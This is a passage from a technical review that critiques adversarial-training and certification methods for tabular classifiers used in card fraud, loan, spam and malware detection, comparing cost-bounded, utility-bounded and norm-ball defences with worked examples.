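On the card payments, the attacker succeeds only by accepting a smaller profit than the defender assumed, as the formula predicts. The pattern on the home loans is similar but less consistent. Models trained for required profits below $500,000 don't completely stop attackers who want more than that, even though the training budgets cover everything such attackers can afford. The likely cause is some failure of the training attack.

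The card payment model for a required profit of $10 scores two points below the one for $0. This is another sign that these figures are noisy, since lowering the required profit strengthens the training attack on every row and should reduce accuracy.

In Kireev and colleagues' conference slides, the models labelled as the strongest defences for card payments are the utility-bounded ones trained for profits of $0 to $50 and the cost-bounded one trained for a budget of $30. None of them is clearly more accurate than the masked model, and several are less accurate. The models trained for $100 and above keep some of the predictive value of the three fields, but their training leaves every payment of $100 or less unaltered.

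The oddest result comes from the home loan model trained for a required profit of $1 million, which is as accurate as the undefended model, yet attacks on it succeed 40% less often. During training, the attack altered only loans above $1 million, which should be a minority if the average successful attack brings in around half that. The network has apparently learned to rely less on fields that are cheap to change for smaller loans too. The theory does not guarantee this gain in robustness without a loss of accuracy.

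### When the defender assumes the wrong attacker

A bank rarely knows whether its attackers have a fixed budget or a profit target, so Kireev and colleagues also tested each defence against the other type of attacker.

Utility-bounded training improved robustness to fixed-budget attackers on both datasets, and the gains were larger when it assumed a smaller required profit. On the home loans data, even the loosest settings helped considerably.

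On the card payments, cost-bounded training protected against profit-seeking attackers, and protected better as the budget rose. On the home loans it gave little protection, and the model trained with a $4,000 budget raised the attacker's average profit above what the undefended model allowed. Kireev and colleagues conclude that cost-bounded training is not effective against an attacker with a different objective.

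Budget size alone explains most of this. On the card payments, a $30 budget already covers every real attack, however much the fraudster is willing to spend. On the home loans, an applicant who wants $300,000 from a $500,000 loan can spend $200,000, which is 50 times the largest budget in cost-bounded training. Half of that pays for ten rounds of credit piggybacking, enough to raise a credit score from 0.5 to 0.9995. The $4,000 model never trained against even one complete round, which costs $10,000. It may well have learned to rely more on credit scores as it learned to rely less on fields that are cheaper to change. The home loan test therefore mainly repeats the earlier finding that greatly underestimating the budget hurts robustness. Training a cost-bounded model with a $200,000 budget would have separated the effect of budget size from that of the objective.

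The rise in profit is also weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because the paper averages profit over successful attacks. Suppose attacks succeed on loans of $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $700,000, with negligible costs. The average profit is $400,000. If training blocks the two smallest, the average rises to $550,000 while the attacker's total falls from $1.6 million to $1.1 million. A defender would care about the total, which the paper doesn't report. The defence was clearly poor, since Kireev and colleagues also saw little improvement in success rates, but it may not have made matters worse.

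### Accuracy against robustness

A fair comparison of the two methods requires models with the same clean accuracy, because a model can always trade accuracy for robustness by ignoring fields. Kireev and colleagues plotted attackers' success and profit against accuracy for all the trained models. Against profit-seeking attackers, utility-bounded training led to lower attacker profit at equal accuracy on both datasets. Against attackers with fixed budgets, cost-bounded training did better at small budgets and utility-bounded training did better at the largest.

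The paper recommends utility-bounded training when the attacker's objective is unknown. This seems right for home loans, where the attacker's gains are very large and vary from row to row. The case is weaker for card payments, where the strictest cost-bounded and utility-bounded models perform worse than masking.

They also considered an attacker who maximises profit within a fixed budget. In preliminary experiments, the results differed only slightly from those for the ordinary fixed-budget attacker.

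### When the attacker can change the gain

All of these tests hold the payment amount fixed. In an appendix to the extended version, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change it, at a cost of $1 for every $1 increase.

An increase of $k$ dollars then leaves the profit exactly where it was:

$$\big(g(x)+k\big)-\big(c(x,x')+k\big)=g(x)-c(x,x')$$

A profit-seeking attacker can therefore raise the amount as far as needed to fool the model, without loss. The training attacks never altered this field, and the utility-bounded models may use it to determine how much weight to give the other three.

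The extra freedom made little difference against undefended models or to cost-bounded training. The utility-bounded models all remained more robust than the undefended one, but their earlier ranking did not hold, and some models trained for a large required profit resisted attacks better than models trained for a small one. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to training with a fixed gain, which seems right. The main text summarises the appendix as showing no significant effect on the results. This understates the change, because a defender who can no longer predict which setting gives more protection has lost the main reason for choosing one.

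### No model trained in a norm ball

Kireev and colleagues compare their defences with no defence, with masking and with each other, but never with the obvious baseline, a TabNet adversarially trained in an ordinary L1 or L-infinity ball. The improvement over the undefended model therefore shows that adversarial training works on these tables, but not that the feature-dependent costs contribute anything.

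The attack experiments don't fill the gap, because the PGD attack that lost to the graph search already used the assumed perturbation costs in its weighted L1 projection, so it was not a norm-ball attack either. The paper closes by claiming that earlier attack and defence methods perform poorly on tabular data, but no experiment supports the claim about defences.

There is some reason to expect the prices to help, since training in a plain L1 ball should reduce the model's reliance on the card as much as on the device. But given the loose relaxation and the unit-dependent attack steps, a plain L1 ball with a well-chosen radius might do as well. Kireev and colleagues' follow-up paper reruns the card-payment experiment with tighter constraints and beats the 2023 method at every budget, so the original relaxation could certainly be improved.

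A fair test would train the same network twice, once with each kind of ball, using the same number of attack steps and choosing the radius and the budget so that both versions have equal clean accuracy. It would then attack both versions using the graph search with its dollar budget.

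## Comparisons with norm-ball training

Other researchers have run versions of the comparison that Kireev and colleagues left out. They trained one model against perturbations in an ordinary norm ball and another against perturbations in a set that lets some features change more than others, then attacked both. None of them trained against a shared monetary budget, so their results are only indirect evidence about the cost ball. Which model does better also depends on what the experiment holds equal between the two.

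### What to hold equal

If changing numeric field A costs $1 per unit and changing numeric field B costs $10 per unit, an attacker with $10 can move A by 10 units or B by 1. Comparing this cost ball with a plain L1 ball requires choosing a radius for the plain ball. If the attack in the cost ball spends the full $10 on A for half of the rows and on B for the rest, its average length is 5.5.

| Rule for the radius | Radius | Largest change to A | Price of the largest change to B |
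|---|---|---|---|
| Same average length as in the cost ball | 5.5 | 5.5 | $55 |
| Include every change that $10 buys | 10 | 10 | $100 |
| Include no change that costs over $10 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

Matching the two balls on length favours the cost ball here. Training on the plain ball leaves out large changes to A that are within the attacker's budget, and loses accuracy by defending against changes to B that exceed it. Length also depends on the features' units, and standardized distances, such as those in *CaFA* (2025), still don't reflect what each change costs the attacker.

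The norm ball can be matched to the attacker's budget in two ways. If it is large enough to cover every change the attacker can make, the trained model probably loses accuracy. With a smaller ball, the model keeps its accuracy but learns to resist only a tenth of the change to feature A that the budget allows.

Comparing the two training methods at equal clean accuracy is fairest, because the defender is choosing how much robustness to get for a given loss of accuracy.

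This rule can still mislead. One method may do better at 95% accuracy and worse at 90%, so comparing a single pair of models isn't enough. A method with more settings to tune also has more chances to get a lucky result. And accuracy is a weak measure when fraud is rare. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit models, includes a card dataset in which only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. A model that approves every payment would be 99.83% accurate, so two models could match on accuracy while one of them catches no fraud. *FraudBench* uses a measure based on precision and recall instead.

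### Weights from the data

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, ran the most extensive comparison. They replaced the usual limit $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ with

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix. If $\Omega$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary norm ball. If $\Omega$ is diagonal, feature $i$ can move by at most $\varepsilon/\Omega_{ii}$, so a larger weight means less room. With $p=1$ and prices on the diagonal, the set would be a cost ball, except that raising and lowering a feature would have to cost the same.

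The experiments used $p=2$ and took the weights from the data or from knowledge of the attacks:

| Version | Source of the weights | Features that get more room |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | inverse of each feature's correlation with the label | those that predict the label well |
| SHAP | inverse of each feature's Shapley value, its share of the credit for the model's output | those the model relies on most |
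| Mask | knowledge of which features the test attacks change | only those features can move |
| Mahalanobis | covariance of the training data | those that vary widely, especially when they move together as usual |
| Mahalanobis, target | covariance of the class that the attacker imitates | the same, judged on harmless examples only |

The Mahalanobis versions measure a change as $\sqrt{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two standardized features have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 has length 1.05, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has length 3.16. Within the same length limit, the training attack can therefore change the two features three times as much when it moves them in the same direction.

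Measuring perturbations using the correlations between features accounts for dependence that a sum of per-feature costs ignores. But these correlations describe how features vary together in ordinary examples, and an attacker doesn't have to preserve them.

For Gaussian data, Erdemir and colleagues also prove a theorem meant to link a perturbation's small Mahalanobis length to a realistic altered row. The proof applies the probability density to the perturbation instead of to the altered row. A spam account 5 units from the average honest account is still at least 4 units away after any change of length 1.

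Each comparison used values of $\varepsilon$ that made the average L2 length of the perturbations about the same. Only malicious examples were altered during training. The attack returns perturbations to the allowed set by radial rescaling, which puts the non-uniform models at a disadvantage because it is the exact projection for an L2 ball but not for a stretched one.

### Results on malware

The clearest result concerns malicious PDF files. The dataset has about 111,000 files with 135 features each. The test attack is EvadeML, which adds, removes and swaps objects in real files, so it doesn't rely on the training attack's assumptions.

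| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked files still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.52% | 11.1% |
| Uniform | 97.64% | 87.4% |
| Mahalanobis, target | 97.83% | 92.9% |

The two adversarially trained models match on average length and almost match on clean accuracy, so this comparison satisfies two of the three criteria. Non-uniform training reduced successful evasions from 12.6% to 7.1%, a drop of over 40%, but training with the uniform ball had already produced most of the improvement over standard training. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found that unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, can protect a model against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. The PDF comparison covers a single perturbation size, the best one for both methods, and has no error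 bars.

On Windows malware, with 2,381 features, the data-based weights had a smaller advantage. Across six perturbation sizes, the best data-based model detected 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points more attacked files than the uniform model, and the masked model detected 2.6 to 7.4 points more. At the largest size, the masked model detected 95.8% of attacked files, the best data-based model 89.7%, and the uniform model 88.4%.

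The mask is a very crude set of perturbation costs, with one finite cost for the features the attacker can change and an infinite cost for the rest. Its success is therefore the best evidence in the paper that knowledge of the attacker is more useful than statistics about the data. The result is also a best case, because Erdemir and colleagues chose the features after seeing which ones the test attacks changed. The attacks either made fixed additions to the file or targeted other models, so none adapted to the defence under test.

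The paper's third dataset, German Credit, adds very little. Of its 1,000 applicants, 70% are good risks, so calling every applicant a good risk would be 70% accurate on the full dataset. The models' clean accuracy was lower, ranging from 64.3% to 69.7%.

### Spam, matched two ways

For spam detection, the dataset has about 41,000 examples with 31 features from Twitter accounts and their posts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the share of attacked spam that the model still detects:

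| Average length | Uniform | Pearson | Mahalanobis, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.1% / 34.4% | 94.0% / 36.0% | 93.9% / 38.3% |
| 0.3 | 92.6% / 58.3% | 91.8% / 65.0% | 92.0% / 67.9% |
| 0.5 | 91.3% / 82.8% | 91.2% / 87.3% | 91.2% / 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 91.1% / 89.6% | 90.6% / 90.7% | 90.5% / 89.1% |
| 1 | 90.5% / 87.3% | 89.9% / 92.0% | 89.8% / 92.5% |

Non-uniform training outperforms uniform training at nearly every length, though Erdemir and colleagues state that it does so at every length. The exception is 0.7, where the uniform model detects slightly more than the Mahalanobis model and is also more accurate.

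When models are matched on clean accuracy, the better training method depends on the accuracy level. At an accuracy of 91.1% to 91.2%, the uniform model of length 0.7 detects 89.6%, more than the two non-uniform models of length 0.5, which detect 87.3% and 86.8%. Non-uniform training is better for a defender who accepts an accuracy just below 90%, since it then detects 92% or more, which no uniform model reached.

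These differences in accuracy may be too small to trust. The uniform model's accuracy rises by 1.5 points when the length goes from 0.1 to 0.3, although a stronger training attack should lower it. The two methods seem about equally robust at equal accuracy, with non-uniform training ahead among the most robust models.

The gaps are far wider in a second set of spam results, which uses standard attacks. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips a prediction, the uniform model detected 53.2% and the Mahalanobis model 88.8% when the changes had an average length of 1. The Mahalanobis model also had higher clean accuracy, at 87.6% compared with 86.5%. But in the first set of results, the uniform model had the higher clean accuracy, at 90.5% compared with 89.8%. The paper describes the setting as the same and doesn't explain the difference, so it is hard to know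 which figures to rely on.

Another result suggests that matching on average length helped the non-uniform models. The uniform model should have had the advantage against ordinary PGD in an L2 ball, because it had trained on that kind of attack. But with an average training length of 0.3 and a test radius of 0.5, it detected 30.5%, compared with 61.8% for the Mahalanobis model.

Perturbation sets with the same average length can have different maximum lengths. No perturbation in an L2 ball can exceed the radius, but some in a stretched set can be much longer than the average, and training on these prepares the model for stronger attacks. Erdemir and colleagues also trained a model with both limits, so that every perturbation had to fit inside the L2 ball too. This model detected 47.9%, so adding the limit removed 44% of the advantage. The extra limit also changes the shape of the set, so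 the loss may not be entirely due to shorter perturbations.

### More room for important features, or less?

The Pearson weights raise a question about what "important" should mean. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, had already built a weighted norm from the same correlations, but they used them the other way round. Their attack, LowProFool, minimizes

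$$\mathcal L(x+r,t)+\lambda\,\|v\odot r\|_p$$

where $r$ is the perturbation and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The vector $v$ contains each feature's correlation with the label, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A change to a feature that predicts the label well therefore counts for more.

Suppose income has a correlation of 0.5 with loan approval and the number of pets has a correlation of 0.05. Ballet and colleagues count a change in income ten times as heavily as an equal change in the number of pets, whereas Erdemir and colleagues allow income to change ten times as much as the number of pets.

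Both choices have a rationale. A human expert reviewing a loan application will check the applicant's income and ignore their pets, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed should leave the income alone. But an attacker who only has to fool the model gains most by changing the features it relies on, so the defender may want to train hardest on those features. Neither argument accounts for the attacker's actual costs, such as the cost of forging a payslip and the expected loss from getting caught. A model based on those costs would need both figures, and the correlation doesn't measure either.

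In the German Credit experiment, Erdemir and colleagues tested their training method against the LowProFool attack. They were surprised that their Pearson weights did best at only two of the larger perturbation sizes. But LowProFool mainly perturbs features with low correlations, which the Pearson weights restrict most during training.

In the paper that introduced it, LowProFool fooled neural networks about 95% of the time on three financial datasets and 86% of the time on a fourth. Its perturbations were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's, but shorter when the features were weighted, so which attack counts as smaller depends on the norm. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) later used four other measures and rated LowProFool the most noticeable of three attacks that have no fixed limit on perturbation size.

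### Certified regions

The results of all these tests depend on the attacks used. Certification proves that no perturbation in a given region changes the model's answer. Erdemir and colleagues adapted two certification methods to weighted regions. The first, based on linear programming, replaces the network's nonlinear units with looser linear bounds and calculates the worst output they permit. For an unweighted norm ball, the calculation subtracts $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu\|_q$, where $\hat\nu$ comes from a backward pass through the network. For a weighted region, that term becomes $\varepsilon\|\Omega^{-1}\hat\nu\|_q$.

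The second method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of a row with random noise added and returns the most common answer. The shape of the noise determines the shape of the certified region. On spam, the two methods certified these shares of examples:

| Training | Linear programming, plain region | Linear programming, Mahalanobis region | Smoothing, equal noise | Smoothing, Mahalanobis noise |
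|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 80.2% | 51.0% | 66.5% |
| Mahalanobis, target | 43.0% | 81.3% | 61.8% | 90.1% |

In each column, both models are tested on the same region, and the one trained with non-uniform perturbations scores higher. With linear programming, it leads by 8 points on the plain region but by only 1 point on the Mahalanobis region, which resembles the perturbation set used in its training.

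The rows don't support Erdemir and colleagues' further conclusion that non-uniform regions give better certification, because the regions differ in size as well as shape. For example, the published formula scales their Pearson weights so that none exceeds 1, which means the weighted region contains the whole plain ball with the same $\varepsilon$. Certifying the larger region should be harder, yet the reported success rate for the uniform model rises from 34.7% to 76.8%.

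The experiment must therefore have used a different scale. Without the scaling step, every Pearson weight would be at least 1, because no correlation exceeds 1, and the region would fit inside the plain ball. That would explain why the region was so much easier to certify.

In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) search for the largest-volume box around each input in which the model's answer provably stays the same, without fixing the box's shape in advance. The boxes they found had larger volumes than uniform boxes, and adversarially trained models had larger boxes than ordinary models. Their method only certifies models that are already trained.

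Such a box would guarantee a defender a minimum price for an attack. To leave the box, an attacker has to push at least one feature past its limit, which costs at least that feature's price per unit times its limit. If A can move by 4 units at $1 each and B by 0.5 units at $10 each, no successful attack costs less than $4. The box with the largest volume doesn't necessarily give the highest guarantee. A box with limits of 4.4 and 0.44 has a smaller volume but guarantees $4.40.

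Work on non-uniform certification continues. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy on images when the noise differs between features. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) certifies ellipsoids whose shape comes from the spread of an input's nearest neighbours.

### Separate limits for each feature

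Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, used costs closer to those attackers face. They trained boosted decision trees to detect spam links on Twitter, using 25 features and about 296,000 training examples. They rated the cost of raising each feature and the cost of lowering it as negligible, low, medium or high. For example, adding servers to a chain of redirects costs a spammer less than moving the whole chain to a smaller geographical area.

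Each rating corresponds to a maximum change, with more room for cheaper changes. Feature $j$ can take any value in

$$[x_j-l_j,\ x_j+h_j]$$

whatever happens to the other features. A decision tree sorts examples by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. When the training algorithm considers a threshold, it finds the examples that the attacker could push across it and assigns each one to whichever side makes the split worse. It then keeps the threshold with the best worst-case result.

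The test attack was much stronger than PGD. It solves a mixed-integer linear program, which finds the evasion with the lowest total cost exactly. Chen and colleagues ran it with four sets of weights, matching four ways of turning the ratings into limits. The costs below are averages, in units of weighted feature change instead of dollars, so a higher number means a more robust model:

| Training | Clean accuracy | False positives | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 | Cost 4 |
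|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| L-infinity, 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| Cost limits, M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| Cost limits, M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
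| Cost limits, M13 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.074 |

The paper emphasizes M6, which beats the first L-infinity model on accuracy, false positives and all four costs. M2, which matches that model's accuracy of about 96.5%, also beats it on every cost. At 94.5% accuracy, however, the L-infinity model has higher evasion costs than M13 on all four measures, though it also produces more false positives. The widest L-infinity model is the most robust but loses a lot of accuracy.

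The headline figure for M2 is a 10.6-fold increase in evasion cost over standard training, by the first measure. The two wider L-infinity models increase the same cost more, by factors of 13.3 and 15.6.

The comparison also changes both the type of limit and the training algorithm. The L-infinity models use an older algorithm by a different team, while the cost-limited models use the new one. On four other datasets, Chen and colleagues ran both algorithms with L-infinity limits, and the new one increased the distance needed for evasion by 25% on average for boosted trees. M6's advantage in cost over the first L-infinity model averages 24%. The better algorithm could therefore explain much of the gain in robustness, although M6 is also more accurate. Running the new algorithm with L-infinity limits on the spam data would have separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the cost limits.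 Chen and colleagues also tried 19 settings of the cost limits but only three of the L-infinity limit.

### Why separate limits are not a budget

Like the L-infinity ball, a box lets the attacker change every feature by its full limit at once. At the earlier prices of $1 per unit of A and $10 per unit of B, a box that includes every change costing $10 must allow 10 units of A and 1 unit of B, so changing both by the full amount costs $20. With 25 features, changing all of them by the full amount would cost $250. To exclude every change that costs more than $10, each limit would have to be 25 times smaller, and the model would then never train on an attacker who spends the full $10 on one feature.

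Giving every feature the same range can capture an L-infinity attacker but not an L1 attacker, contrary to what Chen and colleagues say, because the ranges limit each feature separately and don't add up the costs across features. Their test attack does add up the costs, so they train the models against one kind of attacker and test them against another.

This mismatch may partly explain why wider limits often made the models worse. In the first family of settings, the cost of evasion rose from 0.099 to 0.106 as the limits widened, then fell to 0.034 at the widest. A wide box lets the training attacker move many features at once, and the algorithm may then reject thresholds that would have been expensive to cross in practice.

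The difference matters when a prediction depends on many thresholds, as in an ensemble of 150 trees, but not for a single threshold, which involves only one feature. An earlier method by Calzavara and colleagues gave the attacker a shared budget for a list of allowed changes. Chen and colleagues rejected it because it generally has to check all the combinations of changes, which is slow.

### Standard attacks on the fields an applicant controls

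A simpler approach keeps the standard attacks but holds constant the fields that the attacker can't change. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), using about 396,000 peer-to-peer loans. Their attacks could alter four numeric fields, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, and two categorical fields, loan purpose and postcode.

They trained three types of model on each of several attacks and tested every combination. Two of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD, follow the gradient within an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1. Salt-and-pepper noise ignores the gradient and sets some values to their minimum or maximum, or swaps a category. The scores below are for a transformer, a type of neural network. They give the probability that the model ranks a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one:

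| Trained on | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.861 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.879 |
| A mixture of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.875 |

Robustness transfers completely between FGSM and PGD, but training on either doesn't help against salt-and-pepper noise. The transfer is less impressive than it looks because the two attacks end at the same corner of the ball if the gradient keeps the same signs throughout it, as it does for a linear model. In that case, testing on the other attack is equivalent to testing on the training attack.

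More strangely, the FGSM-trained model does better under attack (0.980) than on unaltered data (0.901). Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute this to the fixed size of the change, which the model learns to recognize. In support of this, the model trained on unaltered data correctly classifies 84.0% of repaid loans both with and without the FGSM attack, which suggests that the attack altered only the defaults. A model can then treat the alteration itself as evidence of default. A real applicant who makes a smaller or different change wouldn't provide that evidence, so 0.980 overstates the protection.

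The same risk applies to any defence that alters rows from only one class during training, including the one by Erdemir and colleagues and a version of cost-bounded training that gives honest rows a budget of zero.

A mask also doesn't solve the problem of scale. The loan study rescales every numeric field to run from 0 to 1, then allows each one to move by 0.1. The highest income in the data is $8.7 million, so if that row survived outlier removal, an applicant could claim an extra $870,000, while the average income is about $74,000. The paper lists budgeted changes as future work.

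### Testing with feasible attacks

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to directly compare perturbations that have feature-dependent costs with uniform ones. Zeng and colleagues study a similar problem, using adversarial training on fraud and loan data and limiting which fields an attacker can change, but their attacks use an L-infinity limit of 0.1 instead of feature-dependent costs.

Their main result comes from attacks on a large set of loans. They first let the attack alter rows freely and then discarded the impossible ones, such as loans whose instalments didn't match the amount and interest rate. On average, only 3.7 successful attacks remained. With the same perturbation budget, 2,832.3 succeeded when the attack respected those rules and the attacker's limits at every step. A test that discards impossible rows only at the end could therefore make a model trained with feature-dependent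 costs and one trained with uniform costs look equally safe, because the attack rarely produces a valid row.

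## Categorical features with a price for each value

Impossible rows cause problems in both training and testing, and the original cost ball contains many of them because of how it handles categories. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the way the method handles categories. They also extended the defence to decision trees, which often beat neural networks on tabular data but have no gradient that PGD can use.

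### Two weaknesses of the first relaxation

Take a customer with an epfl.ch address. In the follow-up paper's price list, a yahoo.com address costs $0.12 from an online shop, and an earthlink.net address costs $50 because it requires an internet subscription. New users can't get an rr.com address at all. Kireev and colleagues' original relaxation multiplies the cheapest of these prices by half the L1 distance. With the vector entries in the order epfl, yahoo, earthlink, rr, it gives these costs:

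| Altered vector | Meaning | Real cost | Relaxed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | yahoo.com | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | earthlink.net | $50 | $0.12 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | rr.com | impossible | $0.12 |
| (0, 0, 0, 165) | rr.com, 165 times over | meaningless | $9.96 |

Every switch costs twelve cents, so a model trained on this set learns to ignore even an rr.com address, which no fraudster can get.

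The other weakness appears in the last row, where a $10 budget lets the vector move far outside the range of real categories and their mixtures.

Attacks do use invalid values when allowed to. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a tree-based network intrusion detector. An attack designed for images put values as high as 247,739 into one-hot columns and changed 81.8% of the predictions. When they converted its output to valid categories, it changed only 42.9%. But an attack built for tables changed 89.2%, so valid rows can be just as damaging if the search is limited to valid values from the start.

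### A cost matrix and a simplex

The new method gives each categorical field a cost matrix $C$, in which the entry $C^{jk}$ is the price of switching from value $j$ to value $k$. Keeping the current value costs nothing, an impossible switch has an infinite price, and the two directions of a switch can have different prices. For the epfl.ch customer, the relevant row of the matrix is

$$w=(0,\ 0.12,\ 50,\ \infty)$$

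and the relaxed cost is a weighted L1 distance, $\sum_k w_k\,|\bar x_k-\bar x_k'|$. Switching to yahoo.com lowers the epfl entry by 1, which is free, and raises the yahoo entry by 1, which costs $0.12. The relaxed cost of a complete switch now equals its true cost for every pair of values, with no factor of one half.

The second change requires the entries of each category vector to be non-negative and sum to 1. These vectors form a simplex, and each one is a mixture of categories, such as 80% epfl.ch and 20% yahoo.com. This rules out the vector with 165 rr.com addresses. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) likewise turns the search over categories into a continuous problem solvable with gradients.

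Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues call the simplex the tightest convex relaxation of the categories. This is true without a budget, but with one, the relaxed set is larger than necessary. With $10, the epfl.ch customer can afford only yahoo.com, yet the relaxed set also contains a vector that is 20% earthlink.net, since a fifth of $50 is $10. The half-MasterCard vectors of the original relaxation remain possible for the same reason.

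Before training, the defender can give an infinite price to any value that costs more than the whole budget. No row within the budget can contain such a value, so the relaxed set shrinks but still contains every real attack. The paper doesn't mention this easy fix.

### Which way the matrix should face

The paper gives the weights as $w=C\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the one-hot vector of the current value. This product selects a column of $C$, but the prices of leaving the current value are in a row, so the formula should be $w=C^{\top}\bar x$. The two formulas agree if $C$ is symmetric, but many of the paper's matrices are not.

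Take the earlier prices for bank applications, $0.10 from a paid email address to a free one and $10 for the reverse. With the values in the order paid, free, the matrix and the two results for an applicant with a paid address, $\bar x=(1,0)^\top$, are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.10\\10&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C\bar x=\begin{pmatrix}0\\10\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{\top}\bar x=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

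Under the printed formula, switching to a free address would cost this applicant $10. Training with a $1 budget would therefore leave out the switch that actually costs ten cents and include the one that actually costs $10.

The effect would be worse for the card payments, where the price of changing an email domain depends only on the new domain. The printed formula would instead price every switch by the customer's current domain, so a yahoo.com user could move to rr.com, or any other domain, for twelve cents. The paper's text correctly describes $w$ as the cost of changing to each other value. The formula is probably a slip in notation, and a correct implementation would use the transpose.

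### Projecting onto both sets at once

After each gradient step, the algorithm must move the perturbed row to the nearest point that lies in every simplex and within the budget. Projecting onto either the simplexes or the budget alone is easy. To project onto a simplex, the algorithm shifts all entries by the same amount and sets negative results to zero, choosing the shift so that the entries add up to 1. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) gives a short proof that sorting the entries finds the right shift.

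Alternating between the two projections reaches a point in both sets, but not necessarily the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm corrects this by adding back, before each projection onto a set, whatever the previous projection onto that set removed. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues call the resulting attack Cat-PGD, which runs 20 rounds of Dykstra's algorithm after every gradient step.

Suppose a gradient step moves the epfl.ch vector to (0.4, 0.1, 1.0, 0.5), and the budget is $10. The simplex projection shifts the entries down by 0.3, except for yahoo, which stops at zero, and gives (0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2). The cost projection then removes rr.com and cuts earthlink.net to 0.2. Rounded to two decimals, the two methods continue as follows:

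| After round | Dykstra's algorithm | Plain alternation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0, 0.20, 0) | (0.10, 0, 0.20, 0) |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.03, 0.20, 0) | (0.28, 0.18, 0.20, 0) |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.14, 0.20, 0) | (0.36, 0.26, 0.20, 0) |
| 20 | (0.55, 0.25, 0.20, 0) | (0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0) |

The gradient step put epfl.ch 0.3 above yahoo.com. The first simplex projection reduced that gap to 0.1 because yahoo.com hit zero. Dykstra's algorithm restores the 0.3 gap, but plain alternation never does. Dykstra's final point is also slightly nearer to the proposal, at a distance of 0.967 compared with 0.977 for plain alternation.

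Twenty rounds are plenty here, but not guaranteed to be enough in general. Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Dykstra's algorithm* that Dykstra's algorithm can stall for an arbitrarily long time. Vestini and Kempf (2025), in *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm*, give an example of projecting onto the intersection of a square and a line in which the algorithm makes no progress until the sixteenth cycle. Their starting point is far outside the square, and nobody has reported a stall in Cat-PGD.

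A defender can avoid the question for this pair of sets. Within the simplices the cost is a weighted sum, so the Lagrangian method used for the original cost ball works again. The defender subtracts $\lambda w$ from the proposed row, projects each field onto its simplex, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the total cost equals the budget. The cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the right value, which is about 0.019 in the example. Thirty halvings would give more than enough precision and take fewer projections than the 40 in Cat-PGD's 20 rounds.

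Cat-PGD also has its own step size, which doesn't depend on the budget, so it avoids the original method's problem of mixing distance with money. But as printed, it adds a multiple of the gradient without dividing by the gradient's length. If the model classifies a row very confidently, the gradient is close to zero and the attack may hardly move.

### Robust embeddings for decision trees

The networks in the follow-up paper begin with an embedding layer, which replaces each category with a short vector of learned numbers. The matrix $Q$ holds these vectors as its columns, so the embedding of a category is $Q\bar x$, and the embedding of a mixture is the weighted average of its categories' vectors. Adversarial training updates $Q$ and the network's remaining parameters $\theta$ together on the altered rows.

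For trees, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues want all the robustness to end up in $Q$, because $Q$ is the only part they transfer. They therefore alternate between two kinds of update:

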